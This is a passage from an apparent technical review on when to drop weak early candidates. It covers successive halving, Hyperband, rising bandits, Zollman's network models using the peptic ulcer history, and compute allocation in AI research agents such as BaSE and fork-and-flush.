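In hyperparameter tuning, each pull trains the same model for one more epoch and usually improves it, whereas in the earlier examples each pull was a fresh run of an unchanged idea. Even a perfectly accurate score after one epoch can therefore be a poor guide to the model's score after 81. Franceschi and colleagues point out that halving depends on the candidates ranking in much the same order at every stage.

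### Two curves that cross

Suppose candidate A learns quickly and then levels off, while candidate B starts badly and ends up better. After n epochs, their error rates in percent are

A: 10 + 10/n, B: 6 + 50/n.

| Epochs | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 22.7% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 11.6% |
| 27 | 10.4% | 7.9% |
| 81 | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The curves cross at ten epochs. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2025) calls a candidate like B a slow starter. If enough of the other candidates resemble A to fill the surviving third, halving drops B after one epoch, even without bad luck.

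More short runs make this worse. Suppose the error rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the tuner compares A and B after nine epochs. With one run each, B comes out ahead 44% of the time by luck. With a hundred runs each, that falls to 6%, because the averages get close to the true nine-epoch error rates, and A's is slightly lower. The same compute could have trained each candidate to the end eleven times.

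### Learners whose curves cross often

How much this matters depends on how often real learning curves cross. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) is a database of learning curves for 28 algorithms on 265 data sets, most of them tabular. The budget in these curves is the number of training examples, not epochs.

One test of halving used five algorithms whose learning curves rarely cross and five whose curves cross often, running each group on 72 of the data sets. With the first group, halving almost always chose the best algorithm or the runner-up. With the second, when the first comparison used only 16 training examples, halving missed both of the top two in about 80% of cases. Random choice would miss them only 60% of the time, so relying on the early scores was worse than choosing at random. The difference between the groups narrowed when halving started at 59 examples.

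These groups were chosen for contrast, so 80% is not a typical error rate, and sixteen examples is a very small starting amount. But the experiment shows that the harm comes largely from the earliest cuts, and that making the first cut later can prevent much of it.

About 14% of the curves in the database either got worse at some point as the training data grew or departed from the usual pattern of diminishing returns. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that separates classes with straight boundaries, had a temporary peak in its error on 37.5% of the 72 data sets. The peak came when the number of training examples was about equal to the number of features (columns in the table). A tuner that eliminated candidates at that point would rank the method by its peak error.

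Other odd curves came from the set-up. Small neural networks sometimes did badly at specific training-set sizes. Yan and colleagues traced this to how the software split the data into batches, which at those sizes left only one or a few examples in the last batch and disrupted training. Standardizing the inputs removed these peaks in error, and rescaling also removed the sudden late improvements that some networks had shown. A research agent that sees a slow start should therefore check for a fault it can repair before it commits compute to a longer run.

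### When one epoch is enough

The best evidence against worrying about slow starters comes from Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*. They simulated searches through 200 random candidates each, using stored learning curves of fully connected neural networks, a simple standard type, on four regression and 13 classification tasks. The most aggressive rule trained every candidate for one epoch, then trained the best three for the full 100 epochs and returned the best of those. This takes 500 epochs, compared with 20,000 for training all 200 candidates fully.

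The one-epoch rule often lost little or no final accuracy, though its loss relative to other methods was statistically significant on at least four of the classification tasks. Egele and colleagues also tried fixed cut-offs at every epoch from 1 to 100. On 16 of the 17 tasks, these offered a better range of trade-offs between compute and accuracy than a version of successive halving. The comparison somewhat favours the fixed cut-offs, because it included 100 of them and only eight settings of successive halving.

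This crude rule works because, in these tasks, some of the models that were best at the end were already among the best after one epoch. Many of the random candidates were also so bad that one epoch was enough to weed them out. In the classification tasks, the learning rate could be anything from 0.00001 to 10, and on a few of these tasks about 80% of the models did worse than a predictor that always gives the same answer.

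The rule also succeeds if only one of its final three candidates is good. It could drop most of the good candidates and still return an excellent model, so its success doesn't show that it would keep a good idea that has no substitute.

The result also doesn't carry over easily to language models, which usually see most of their training text only once, so one epoch can be the whole run. When Wen and colleagues compared optimizers on language models, the ranking changed well into training.

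The evidence therefore differs by task. Early rankings could be badly wrong on tabular data when the candidates were quite different algorithms and the first sample was tiny. When the candidates were random settings of simple networks, selecting after one epoch usually kept at least one very good model. A research agent that adjusts the learning rate of its current recipe is closer to the simple-network case, while one that compares a new architecture with an old one may be closer to the tabular case.

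### Predicting the rest of the curve

If the current score is misleading, a tuner could instead rank candidates by their predicted final score. Between epochs 3 and 9, B's error falls by 11 percentage points and A's by 2, so even a rough forecast might keep the tuner from dropping B.

Lin and colleagues tested this idea on a large dataset from the online advertising company Criteo, where the task is to predict whether someone will click on an ad. They trained 512 candidates for each of three neural network architectures. In each of 100 trials per setting, they drew 256 of these candidates and simulated successive halving, with no cuts during the first tenth of training. One version ranked candidates by their recent scores, and the other used a latent Kronecker Gaussian process. This statistical model is built on the assumption that candidates with similar hyperparameters have similar learning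 curves, and it gives an uncertainty for each forecast.

At equal compute, ranking candidates by their predicted final scores didn't beat ranking them by their current scores. The statistical model needs complete learning curves to make predictions, so Lin and colleagues gave it 8, 16, 32 or 64 fully trained candidates and counted the compute used to train them. Training 64 uses a quarter of the compute needed to train all 256 candidates before any are dropped. Using that compute for a longer shortlist instead of prediction gave better results in every experiment. When halving on current scores returned 32 or more of the 256 candidates, the shortlist matched the best possible result in all 100 trials.

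A lab that has already trained many models of the same architecture could reuse their curves without further training, and Lin and colleagues expect prediction to look better in that case. They leave the question of whether curves transfer between architectures to future work. An unfamiliar idea has few relevant old curves, so a forecast is likely to be least reliable where wrongly dropping a good idea would do the most harm.

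Forecasts can also be overconfident. Egele and colleagues tested a method that fits a standard formula to the start of each curve and drops a candidate if the fit suggests it will probably end up worse than the best one so far. Raising the required probability from 50% to 95% hardly changed how many epochs the method used, and even at 95% it sometimes lost accuracy. A 95% threshold therefore does not limit false negatives to 5%. The formulas also fit the least regular curves worst. Yan and colleagues found that the typical squared error of a power-law fit was more than ten times larger for curves that got worse at some point than for curves that never did.

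### How long a rising bandit has to run

Bandit theorists have studied the same problem with arms that improve when the learner pulls them. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) proves that knowing the arms improve is not enough for a learner to do well. In one two-arm problem with no noise, every rule loses at least about γT/12 in total reward over T pulls, where γ is the largest gain that one pull can bring, so the average loss per pull does not shrink however long the search runs. An arm that has been flat for a hundred pulls might jump on the next one, and the learner can find out only by pulling it again.

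A rising bandit therefore adds the assumption of diminishing returns, under which each pull of an arm adds no more than the previous pull did. This puts a ceiling on what an arm can still become. Without noise, its reward after T pulls is at most

latest reward + (remaining pulls) × (latest gain).

Candidates A and B both satisfy the assumption. After nine epochs, A's error is 11.1%, and the last epoch reduced it by 0.14 points. Seventy-two more epochs at that rate would bring it down to about 1%, so the tuner can't rule out A. It can't rule out B either. After 19 epochs each, A's error can fall no lower than 8.7%, and B's is already 8.6%, so the tuner can drop A with certainty, nine epochs after the crossing.

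The sudden late improvements in the LCDB database break this assumption, and a ceiling based on diminishing returns would then be too low.

*Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues, 2024) studies rising bandits with a fixed budget. It defines the best arm as the one that would have the highest expected reward if it received all T pulls, so which arm is best depends on T. With a total budget of five epochs, A is the better choice, so dropping B isn't a false negative.

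The paper proposes two algorithms, R-UCBE and R-SR. R-UCBE estimates the highest reward each arm could reach, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and pulls the arm with the highest total. Like UCB-E, it needs to know how hard the problem is. R-SR doesn't need this information. It follows the same schedule as successive rejects, but ranks arms only on their most recent results, because older results don't reflect how well an arm performs now.

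If the budget T is large enough, R-SR's probability of choosing the wrong arm falls exponentially with T, at the same rate as for ordinary successive rejects apart from constants. The budget is large enough if, before each cut, the best arm has levelled off enough that its remaining possible gain is less than half of its final lead over at least one surviving rival, which means it has already overtaken that rival.

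No cleverer algorithm can avoid a requirement of this kind. Suppose the gain from an arm's nth pull is at most proportional to n^(−β), so that a larger β means a curve that flattens sooner. Mussi and colleagues prove that, with enough arms, any rule can do as badly as a random guess on some problem unless T is at least

the sum over the worse arms of (1/(8Δᵢ))^(1/(β−1)),

where Δᵢ is arm i's gap to the best arm after T pulls. Each worse arm needs enough pulls to establish that it won't overtake later. The proof uses arms without any noise, so the requirement has nothing to do with unlucky scores.

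For curves like A and B, β is 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, an arm that ends up 0.01 behind the best one then adds 12.5 pulls to the proven minimum. If β is 1.5, it adds about 156. The proofs for R-SR require even larger budgets. With equal gaps and β = 2, these budgets grow roughly with the square of the number of arms, while the proven minimum grows in proportion to that number.

Mussi and colleagues also simulated five arms, with the best arm changing after 185 pulls. With budgets below 185, every algorithm they tested chose wrongly more than 20% of the time. R-UCBE began to choose correctly soon after that point, but R-SR's error rate fell below 5% only with budgets above 1,000.

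R-SR's schedule explains most of that delay. With a total budget of 500, it chooses between its two finalists after 139 pulls of each, so an arm that takes the lead at 185 pulls is still behind. With a budget of 1,000, it chooses after 279 pulls of each and compares them on roughly the last 70, all of which come after that arm has taken the lead.

R-UCBE can identify the right arm earlier because it favors arms whose performance is still rising, but it also uses many pulls on the wrong arms. It often identified the right arm without having trained it much, so R-SR would have been better for a user who wanted a finished model at the end of the search.

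### Hyperband's hedge

A tuner rarely knows where the learning curves will cross, so Hyperband runs successive halving several times, making the first cut at a different point each time. Each run, called a bracket, gets new random candidates and roughly the same amount of compute. Franceschi and colleagues describe Hyperband as a remedy for choosing too small a minimum budget.

A maximum of 81 epochs and a reduction factor of 3 give five brackets. A bracket with s cuts starts with 5 × 3^s/(s + 1) candidates, rounded up. The last column below assumes that survivors continue from their saved state instead of restarting.

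| First cut | Candidates at the start | Candidates trained for all 81 epochs | Epochs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 81 | 1 | 297 |
| After 3 epochs | 34 | 1 | 276 |
| After 9 epochs | 15 | 1 | 279 |
| After 27 epochs | 8 | 2 | 324 |
| None | 5 | 5 | 405 |
| Total | 143 | 10 | 1,581 |

Only the five candidates in the last bracket are guaranteed a full run. The eight in the bracket above are not cut before epoch 27, so a slow starter among them is safe if it overtakes the others before then.

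Suppose that 10% of random candidates behave like B and the rest behave like A. With 1,485 epochs, a tuner could run the 81-candidate bracket five times. It would start about 40 candidates like B and lose all of them at the first cut, because each run has more than enough candidates like A to fill the 27 surviving places. Hyperband trains 13 candidates past the crossing before making any cut among them, including five that it never cuts. There is a 75% chance that at least one of these 13 is like B, and such a candidate would win.

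This protection weakens quickly if slow starters are rare. If only 1% of candidates behave like B, the chance is 12%.

Because it hedges, Hyperband tries only 143 candidates, while five rounds of pure halving try 405 with slightly less compute. If the curves never cross and there is no noise, success depends mainly on having a very good candidate in the pool. The chance of having at least one from the top 1% is 98% with 405 candidates and 76% with 143. Someone who already knew where to make the first cut would do better to use all their compute on that one bracket. Egele and colleagues left Hyperband out of their comparison for this reason, since they were already testing halving at many settings.

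Hyperband protects slow starters as a group but gives each one little protection. A given candidate has a 13 in 143 chance, about 9%, of landing in one of the last two brackets. That is acceptable for learning rates drawn at random, but an agent with one promising new architecture shouldn't assign it to a bracket at random. If the agent has reason to expect a slow start, it can put the architecture in the last bracket and draw the other candidates at random.

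### Pausing instead of deleting

The tuner can also save a candidate's state when it stops training it, so that training can resume later. Asynchronous successive halving, a version for many machines in parallel, does this. Franceschi and colleagues explain that it promotes a candidate as soon as its score is in the top fraction of those that have reached the same stage, without waiting for the rest. A candidate that just misses can still move up once enough weaker ones have reached that stage.

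Freeze-thaw Bayesian optimization, which Kevin Swersky, Jasper Snoek and Ryan Adams proposed in 2014, pauses candidates and predicts their final scores from their learning curves. At each step it can start a new candidate or resume a paused one whose predicted final score now looks competitive. If the early leaders level off at a disappointing score, a paused candidate that started slowly may become worth resuming.

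Saved models take up storage, but resuming one takes much less compute than repeating its first epochs. Deciding when to resume is harder, because a paused candidate produces no new scores. Under asynchronous halving, B stays paused as long as most new candidates look like A after one epoch. B is no longer eliminated, but it gets a fair test only if a forecast predicts that it will do well or the tuner has reserved some compute for paused candidates.

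## Peptic ulcer and bandit models of scientific communities

When scientists stop testing a hypothesis, they get no new evidence about it, just as a paused candidate gets no new scores. Philosophers of science often illustrate this with peptic ulcers, open sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the nineteenth century on, some researchers blamed stomach acid and others blamed bacteria. By the middle of the twentieth century, nearly all researchers worked on acid, and doctors treated ulcers with antacids and surgery. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that turned out to be the main cause.

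In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. His staining method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria such as *H. pylori*. According to the usual account, researchers believed this single study and dropped the bacterial hypothesis for about thirty years.

### Had researchers already given up?

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, examined whether much bacterial research remained for Palmer to stop. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953 and found 162 relevant papers. Only four named bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among other factors. The string "acid" appeared in 145 of the papers.

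The hypothesis had therefore lost most of its support before Palmer published. Radomski and colleagues describe several likely reasons. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. One early researcher, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection started in the mouth and throat and advised surgeons to remove the infected tissue, which was dangerous and impractical. Surgeons also had some success treating ulcers by cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion, and the rise in ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War drew attention to stress.

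In bandit terms, the bacterial hypothesis looks more like an arm that was tried too rarely than one that was eliminated. Nobody had ruled out bacteria, but the other explanations offered treatments that seemed to work.

The text analysis covers only one decade of English-language papers, so it can't show when the decline began. Software assigned the subject labels for 80 of the 186 search results without human review, so the search may have missed some papers on bacteria. Even so, four papers out of 162 is hard to reconcile with an active research programme that one study ended.

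Radomski and colleagues also doubt that a widely read mistake would mislead a whole field in this way, because wide circulation gives more people a chance to find it. Palmer even cited an earlier study that had warned about the staining method. Radomski and colleagues conclude that the ulcer case doesn't show that sharing results can harm science, and that a better historical example may be hard to find. The argument for such harm therefore rests mainly on mathematical models.

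### Zollman's model

The best-known of these models comes from Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), who adapted it from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. A group of scientists can use an old method with a known success rate or a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, give the values in Zollman's simulations. The old method succeeds 50% of the time, and the scientists know that the new one succeeds either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. In fact it is the better one. The simulation then runs as follows:

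1. Each scientist starts with a random belief between 0 and 1, the probability that the new method is better.
2. Scientists with a belief above 0.5 try the new method 1,000 times. The others use the old one.
3. All scientists see their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until everyone uses the old method, or until everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

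If a scientist sees s successes and f failures of the new method, the odds that it is better are multiplied by

(0.501/0.499)^(s − f).

A single batch of 1,000 trials is weak evidence about which method is better. The new method is better, but about 46% of its batches have fewer than 500 successes, and each of these lowers scientists' belief that it is better. The old method's success rate is already known, so its results don't change anyone's belief, and once all the scientists use the old method, they never return to the new one.

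As with the hot stove effect, the reverse mistake of favoring a worse new method can't last, because anyone who kept using the method would keep collecting evidence against it.

Zollman compared three networks of scientists. In a ring, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a ring with one scientist at the centre who exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. In 10,000 runs for each network and size, the ring found the better method most often and the complete network least often, though the complete network was much faster. With ten scientists, the ring found the better method in about 97% of runs and the complete network in about 89%.

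He then tested every possible network of three to six scientists. Among networks of six, the share of possible links that existed predicted failure better than any other standard network measure. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would split the group in two. The five fastest had every possible link or lacked at most three.

### How shared bad luck ends the search

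Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who initially assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to a new treatment being better than the old one. Only C and D think it is more likely than not to be better, so they test it. The new treatment is better, but each experiment has a 40% chance of a result that counts against it, compared with 60% if the treatment were worse.

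Both experiments go badly with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the researchers share these results, even D's belief falls to 0.46, and all four go back to the old treatment for good. If D had seen only her own result, her belief would have been 0.56, and she would have run another experiment.

Suppose the work continues and every later experiment has the same 60% chance of a favourable result. With full sharing, the four researchers eventually abandon the better treatment 44% of the time. D would face the same risk alone, because everyone sees the same evidence and D is always the last to give up. If C and D never share their results, C gives up 67% of the time and D 44%, but both give up only 30% of the time, because there are two separate chances of keeping the treatment instead of one. However, A and B then never learn that the treatment works.

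A general limit follows from Bayes' rule. If the new method is better, a scientist who starts with a belief p above one half has a probability of at most

(1 − p)/p

of ever falling to one half. The true probability is close to this limit when each batch of evidence is weak. In a complete network, the scientist who matters is the one with the highest initial belief. If K scientists start with beliefs spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the limit averages about 1/(K − 1), which is 11% for ten scientists and 1% for a hundred.

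Simulations come close to both figures. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the complete network of a hundred scientists failed 0.88% of the time. They attribute the improvement in large groups to the greater amount of data. The calculation suggests another cause: a large group is more likely to include someone who is almost certain the new method is better and will keep testing it through a long run of bad results.

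### Stubborn scientists

In 2010 Zollman published a second version of the model, in which the scientists don't know the success rate of either method. Each scientist starts with some imaginary successes and failures for each method, which determine their initial opinion and how much weight it has. The number of each is drawn at random between zero and a chosen maximum. Zhou and colleagues also use imaginary results to stop a greedy learner from giving up too soon.

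With a maximum of 4, one batch of 1,000 real trials outweighs the initial opinion, and the ring again beats the complete network. With a maximum of about 3,000, the networks of seven scientists do about equally well. When initial opinions are even firmer, the complete network does best, because no one gives up a method after a few bad rounds and everyone eventually sees enough data to agree.

The ring does worse as opinions become firmer because its members see too little evidence to change their minds. Many of these groups still disagree after 10,000 rounds. Stubbornness or limited sharing alone can keep a group from dropping a good method after unlucky results, but the two together can also keep it from dropping a bad method.

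### Only in hard problems

Rosenstock and colleagues repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the ring's advantage soon disappears. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per batch, the advantage was less than two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and zero at 52.5% or above.

The table gives the gap between the two methods in units of σ, the standard deviation of the success rate in one batch.

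| Success rate of the new method | Gap to the old method | Chance that a batch has fewer than 500 successes | Advantage of the ring over the complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 0.06σ | 46% | about 8 points |
| 51% | 0.63σ | 25% | under 2 points |
| 52.5% | 1.6σ | 5% | none |

If each batch counts as one training run, an idea that leads by 0.5σ lies just below the middle row. For ten researchers in this model, hiding results would add at most a few percentage points to the chance of keeping such an idea. Limiting communication is valuable only when the improvement is so small that a research agent with a few dozen runs would have little chance of detecting it.

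The ring also has a larger advantage when the group is smaller or each batch contains fewer trials. Smaller batches matter because the scientists reconsider their choice more often for the same total data, which is the same problem as checking after every run.

The delay is much longer in large groups. A hundred scientists arranged in a ring always found the better method, but they took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree. In a complete network, they found it 99.12% of the time and took an average of only 20 rounds.

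Rosenstock and colleagues point out that hiding results makes little sense as a remedy because it helps only when good data are already scarce. They suggest that scientists should share everything but keep testing an option that looks worse, or require more data before they reject it. A related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this. Its eight scientists usually choose the option with the best average so far, but sometimes try the other one. When they try the other one 5% of the time, scientists in a ring earn more than those in a complete network. At 35%, those in the complete network earn more, because someone is always testing the neglected option and everyone can learn from the results.

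### Transient diversity

The finding that has held up better is that a group needs to spread its work over several options for a while before it agrees on one. Philosophers call this transient diversity. Zollman accepts in his more recent review (*Beliefs and Social Networks*, 2025) that the benefit depends on how hard the problem is. People can usually solve an easy problem on their own, so keeping them on different options adds little.

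*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews the ways models produce this diversity. Besides sparse networks and stubbornness, these include distrust between groups, companies that keep their results secret, and the unfair dismissal of some scientists' work. All of them work by slowing agreement, and many would be impractical or unethical as policy. A few scientists who never change their minds can also prevent the group from agreeing at all.

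Wu and O'Connor prefer to have funding bodies coordinate who works on what. This addresses an incentive problem, since a scientist who tests an unpromising option risks having little to show for it, while everyone shares the information. They also favour rules that make companies share their research, and more support for scholars whose work others tend to overlook.

Experiments with people give mixed support for sparse networks. In an experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, teams of six developed technologies by building on earlier discoveries. Teams whose members saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. But Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that groups with fewer connections generally did worse at solving problems. Both experiments involved searching among many possible solutions, so neither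 directly tests the two-method model.

A group can stay diverse even when its members see each other's solutions. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members adopted a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. Members moved to different improvements, so the group kept several lines of work going.

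### When each agent explores only for itself

The scientists in Zollman's model always choose the option that currently looks best. But people often make several decisions in a row, and may try an uncertain option early because the information will help them later. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines whether these small efforts add up to enough exploration overall.

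In their model, a sequence of agents chooses between two arms, and each pull either succeeds or fails. Each agent sees all earlier results, makes a fixed number of decisions and then leaves. All agents start with the same prior beliefs, and each one plays the best possible strategy for its own decisions. Agents can also skip a turn, and each pull slightly reduces their payoff, so they don't explore when they have nothing to gain.

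Banihashem and colleagues prove that, for any number of decisions per agent, the agents have a positive probability of abandoning the better arm for good after a limited number of pulls. When pull costs are small, their expected total loss therefore grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. This holds whether an agent cares about its total reward, its best result or its worst. The theorem doesn't give the size of the probability, and the result can fail outside the model. If rewards had no noise and each agent made two decisions and cared only about the better result, the first agent would try both arms and learn which was better.

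The earlier example, with a familiar arm at 0.5 and a new arm at either 0.6 or 0.4, shows how large this effect might be. Suppose the new arm is the better one and each agent makes five decisions to maximise its own total. The agents then abandon the new arm for good once its failures outnumber its successes by one, which happens 67% of the time. With ten decisions each, they abandon it once failures lead by two, which happens 44% of the time. The most patient single player in that example abandoned it only about 1% of the time. The agents together may search for just as long as that player, but none of them counts the benefit to later agents.

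These models suggest a risk for many copies of one AI agent that read a common log of results, although none of the studies tested this inference. Copies of the same model are likely to start with similar opinions of an idea, so the group may have no unusually confident member to keep testing it after a bad start. If ten copies all begin with a belief of 0.6 in a good idea and update on the same log, their chance of abandoning it is at most 0.4/0.6, or 67%, the same limit as for one copy. The limit was 11% for ten scientists with varied beliefs. If each copy also works for only one short session, it has little reason to spend runs on evidence that later copies will use. One remedy would be to set a minimum number of runs for each idea in advance and assign particular copies to complete them whatever the early results. This would be better than hiding the log, which would waste data.

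## AI research agents that share a budget among competing lines of work

Guaranteeing every idea a fixed minimum of compute leaves less for the most promising ones. Several teams that built research agents in 2025 and 2026 therefore looked for more flexible ways to divide a budget. Their systems divide it among competing options, which may be parallel searches, copies of a project or written plans, and differ in how they treat an option after a weak early score.

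### Ten attempts at the same problem

One common type of research agent improves a program by evolution. A language model proposes a change, an evaluator scores the new program, and the best version so far becomes the starting point for the next proposal. Xing, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* that such searches sometimes get stuck at a low score, even when others with identical settings do well.

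Xing and colleagues propose BaSE, which runs ten searches side by side and treats each one as an arm of a bandit problem. Every search gets one model call at the start. A bandit rule then assigns each later call to one of the searches, up to a total of 512 calls, and BaSE returns the best program that any search has found. They tried UCB, Thompson sampling and EXP3.P as the rule. EXP3.P picks arms at random, with odds that favour high scores. It doesn't assume that an arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, an assumption that fails here because a search usually improves as it gets more calls.

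One test problem, the Heilbronn problem, is to place 11 points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Another, MinMaxDist, is to place 16 points so that the largest and smallest distances between them are as similar as possible. A score of 1 matches the best published solution. The table gives average scores over ten repetitions, with standard errors. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are small open language models.

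| Method | Heilbronn, Qwen | MinMaxDist, Qwen | MinMaxDist, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search with all 512 calls | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.960 ± 0.004 | 0.84 ± 0.02 |
| Ten searches, chosen at random | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.970 ± 0.012 | 0.90 ± 0.11 |
| Ten searches, taking turns | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.960 ± 0.007 | 0.95 ± 0.11 |
| Ten searches, UCB | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.960 ± 0.005 | 0.95 ± 0.10 |
| Ten searches, EXP3.P | 0.87 ± 0.11 | 0.966 ± 0.010 | 0.85 ± 0.11 |
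| Ten searches, Thompson sampling | 0.87 ± 0.17 | 0.960 ± 0.004 | 0.86 ± 0.10 |

The rise from 0.68 to 0.87 on the Heilbronn problem reflects two changes. Ten searches replaced one, and Thompson sampling chose among them. Ten searches that simply take turns reach 0.72, so the bandit rule itself adds about 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.18 if the two results are independent. UCB and EXP3.P have smaller standard errors, but they still beat taking turns by only about 1.3 standard errors.

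Adaptive choice has a clearer advantage in speed. Thompson sampling reliably reached a score of 0.70 on the Heilbronn problem after 101 rounds, compared with 367 for random choice. Over seven such comparisons, it needed about 40% fewer rounds on average. EXP3.P was less consistent. On a third problem, packing 26 circles, it took 139 rounds to reach a score of 0.95, while random choice took 56.

The bandit rules had no visible benefit on MinMaxDist. Random choice had the highest average with the Qwen model. With the Llama model, Thompson sampling and EXP3.P scored about 0.1 below taking turns, but the error bars are too wide to show that either rule did harm.

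All ten arms use the same model, prompt and evaluator, so they are repeated attempts at one problem rather than different ideas. As in the many-arms case, losing one good arm does little harm, so the results are weak evidence about whether the same rules would keep an idea that has no substitute. Splitting the budget among too many searches also hurts performance. Pools of 5, 10 or 20 searches usually worked best, while a pool of 50 leaves only about ten calls for each.

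### When spread is worth more than a high average

BaSE returns only its best program, so the other 511 scores don't matter. Standard bandit rules maximise the total reward instead. The two goals can favour different arms, for example when arm A has a mean of 0.6 and a σ of 0.05, and arm B has a mean of 0.5 and a σ of 0.2, both with normally distributed results.

| Pulls | Expected best result from A | Expected best result from B |
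|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

With three or more pulls, B is the better choice for anyone who needs a single excellent result. A pull of B has about an 11% chance of scoring above 0.75, compared with 0.1% for A. Successive elimination would still drop B because its mean is lower, and more data would make that more certain. An agent that pulls each arm three times and keeps the one with the higher average drops B about 80% of the time. If it instead keeps the arm with the higher best score, it drops B about 44% of the time.

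Vincent Cicirello and Stephen Smith introduced this as the max k-armed bandit problem in 2005, and later work also calls it the extreme bandit problem. Algorithms for it estimate how high an arm's best results might go, which is harder than estimating an average because the best results are rare and may not appear in the first few pulls.

The argument for B also depends on where the spread in its scores comes from. If every program from arm B is worth 0.5 and the evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of ten will still score about 0.81, but it will be worth only 0.5. BaSE avoids this problem because its evaluators always give the same program the same score.

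*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) measured when attempts by the same agent differ most. Three language models searched for assignments that satisfy as many clauses as possible in random logic formulas with 10 to 100,000 variables. Runs of the same model gave similar results when the formula was very easy or far too hard. They differed most when the model closed about half of the gap between random guessing and a strong conventional solver. A single weak attempt is therefore least informative on problems of intermediate difficulty, where another attempt could score much higher.

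### Keeping one branch in four

Cai and colleagues also studied agents that work on one project for hours or days. In eight runs of the same agent on one programming-contest problem, the final scores ranged from 68 to 100. Each run mostly refined an approach it had found early, and the gaps between the runs stayed wide even after much more compute.

Their remedy, fork-and-flush, periodically restarts the agent's thinking without deleting its work:

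1. Four agents start from nothing, and each gets about 6% of the budget. The one with the highest score becomes the leader.
2. The leader works alone until a third of the budget is gone.
3. Four new branches copy the leader's files but not its chat history. Each gets about 6% of the budget, and the branch with the highest score becomes the new leader.
4. The leader works alone until two thirds of the budget is gone, and then the agent forks once more in the same way.

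By this arithmetic, the three rounds use about 72% of the budget. The branches that the method discards receive 54% of the total budget, which leaves only about 46% for the branch that survives.

Even so, fork-and-flush did better than giving one run the whole budget. Cai and colleagues compared the methods on 13 tasks, scoring the runs on each task from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, a single run 0.47, and the best of four independent runs, each with a quarter of the budget, 0.54. Fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. On 11 of the tasks, the researchers also tested its two parts separately. Forking alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.57, and clearing the chat history alone raised it to 0.55. Doing both raised it to 0.71.

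These averages show that the method's benefits outweigh its losses on most tasks, but they don't measure how often a discarded branch would have won with more time. There is some reason to expect such cases, because the selection rule scores each branch by the best result anywhere in its history, including the one it inherited from the leader. If a branch switches to a new approach and reaches 95% of the leader's score in its 6% of the budget, the rule counts that as no progress and ranks the branch below one that slightly improved the old approach.

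In each later round of the experiment, two of the four branches were told to try a fundamentally different approach, even if the score got worse at first. If short trials put new approaches at a large disadvantage, these branches should have won far fewer than half of the rounds. They won 81 of 178, or 46%, which is consistent with no difference between them and the other two branches. However, the agents may have largely ignored the instruction, so this is only weak evidence that the trials are long enough.

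### The task where a single run won

In the exception among the 13 tasks, an agent must solve 200 instances of a mathematical problem used in encryption. A single run solved 155 on average, fork-and-flush 145 and the best of four 141. Forking alone reached 147 and clearing the chat history alone 148, so every kind of interruption was associated with a lower score than the single run.

One possible reason is that the agent lost solutions when it discarded branches. The score counts solved instances, and the discarded branches may have solved some that the winner had not. Clearing the history discards no branches, though, so this can't explain the whole difference. An agent may also need its chat history to continue a long calculation. Some working sessions on this task lasted up to two days because the agent's own programs took so long to run. But long sessions alone don't explain the difference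 either, since they also occurred on a task where fork-and-flush doubled the score of a single run.

### Agents that give up too late

An agent can drop good ideas too early, but it can also make the opposite mistake of never abandoning a weak approach. Cai and colleagues first tried to prevent this by forking when progress stopped, but in 15 of 25 runs the agent used up its budget before the trigger fired.

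Forking after a fixed period without improvement worked poorly for three reasons. Small improvements kept resetting the waiting period, so an agent could keep making slight gains with a poor approach without ever appearing to stall. The amount of budget a step used also varied up to sixfold between runs of the same task, so any fixed waiting period was too short for some runs and too long for others. Finally, a wait long enough to avoid forking at random pauses, such as a fifth of the budget, delayed the first fork until late in the run.

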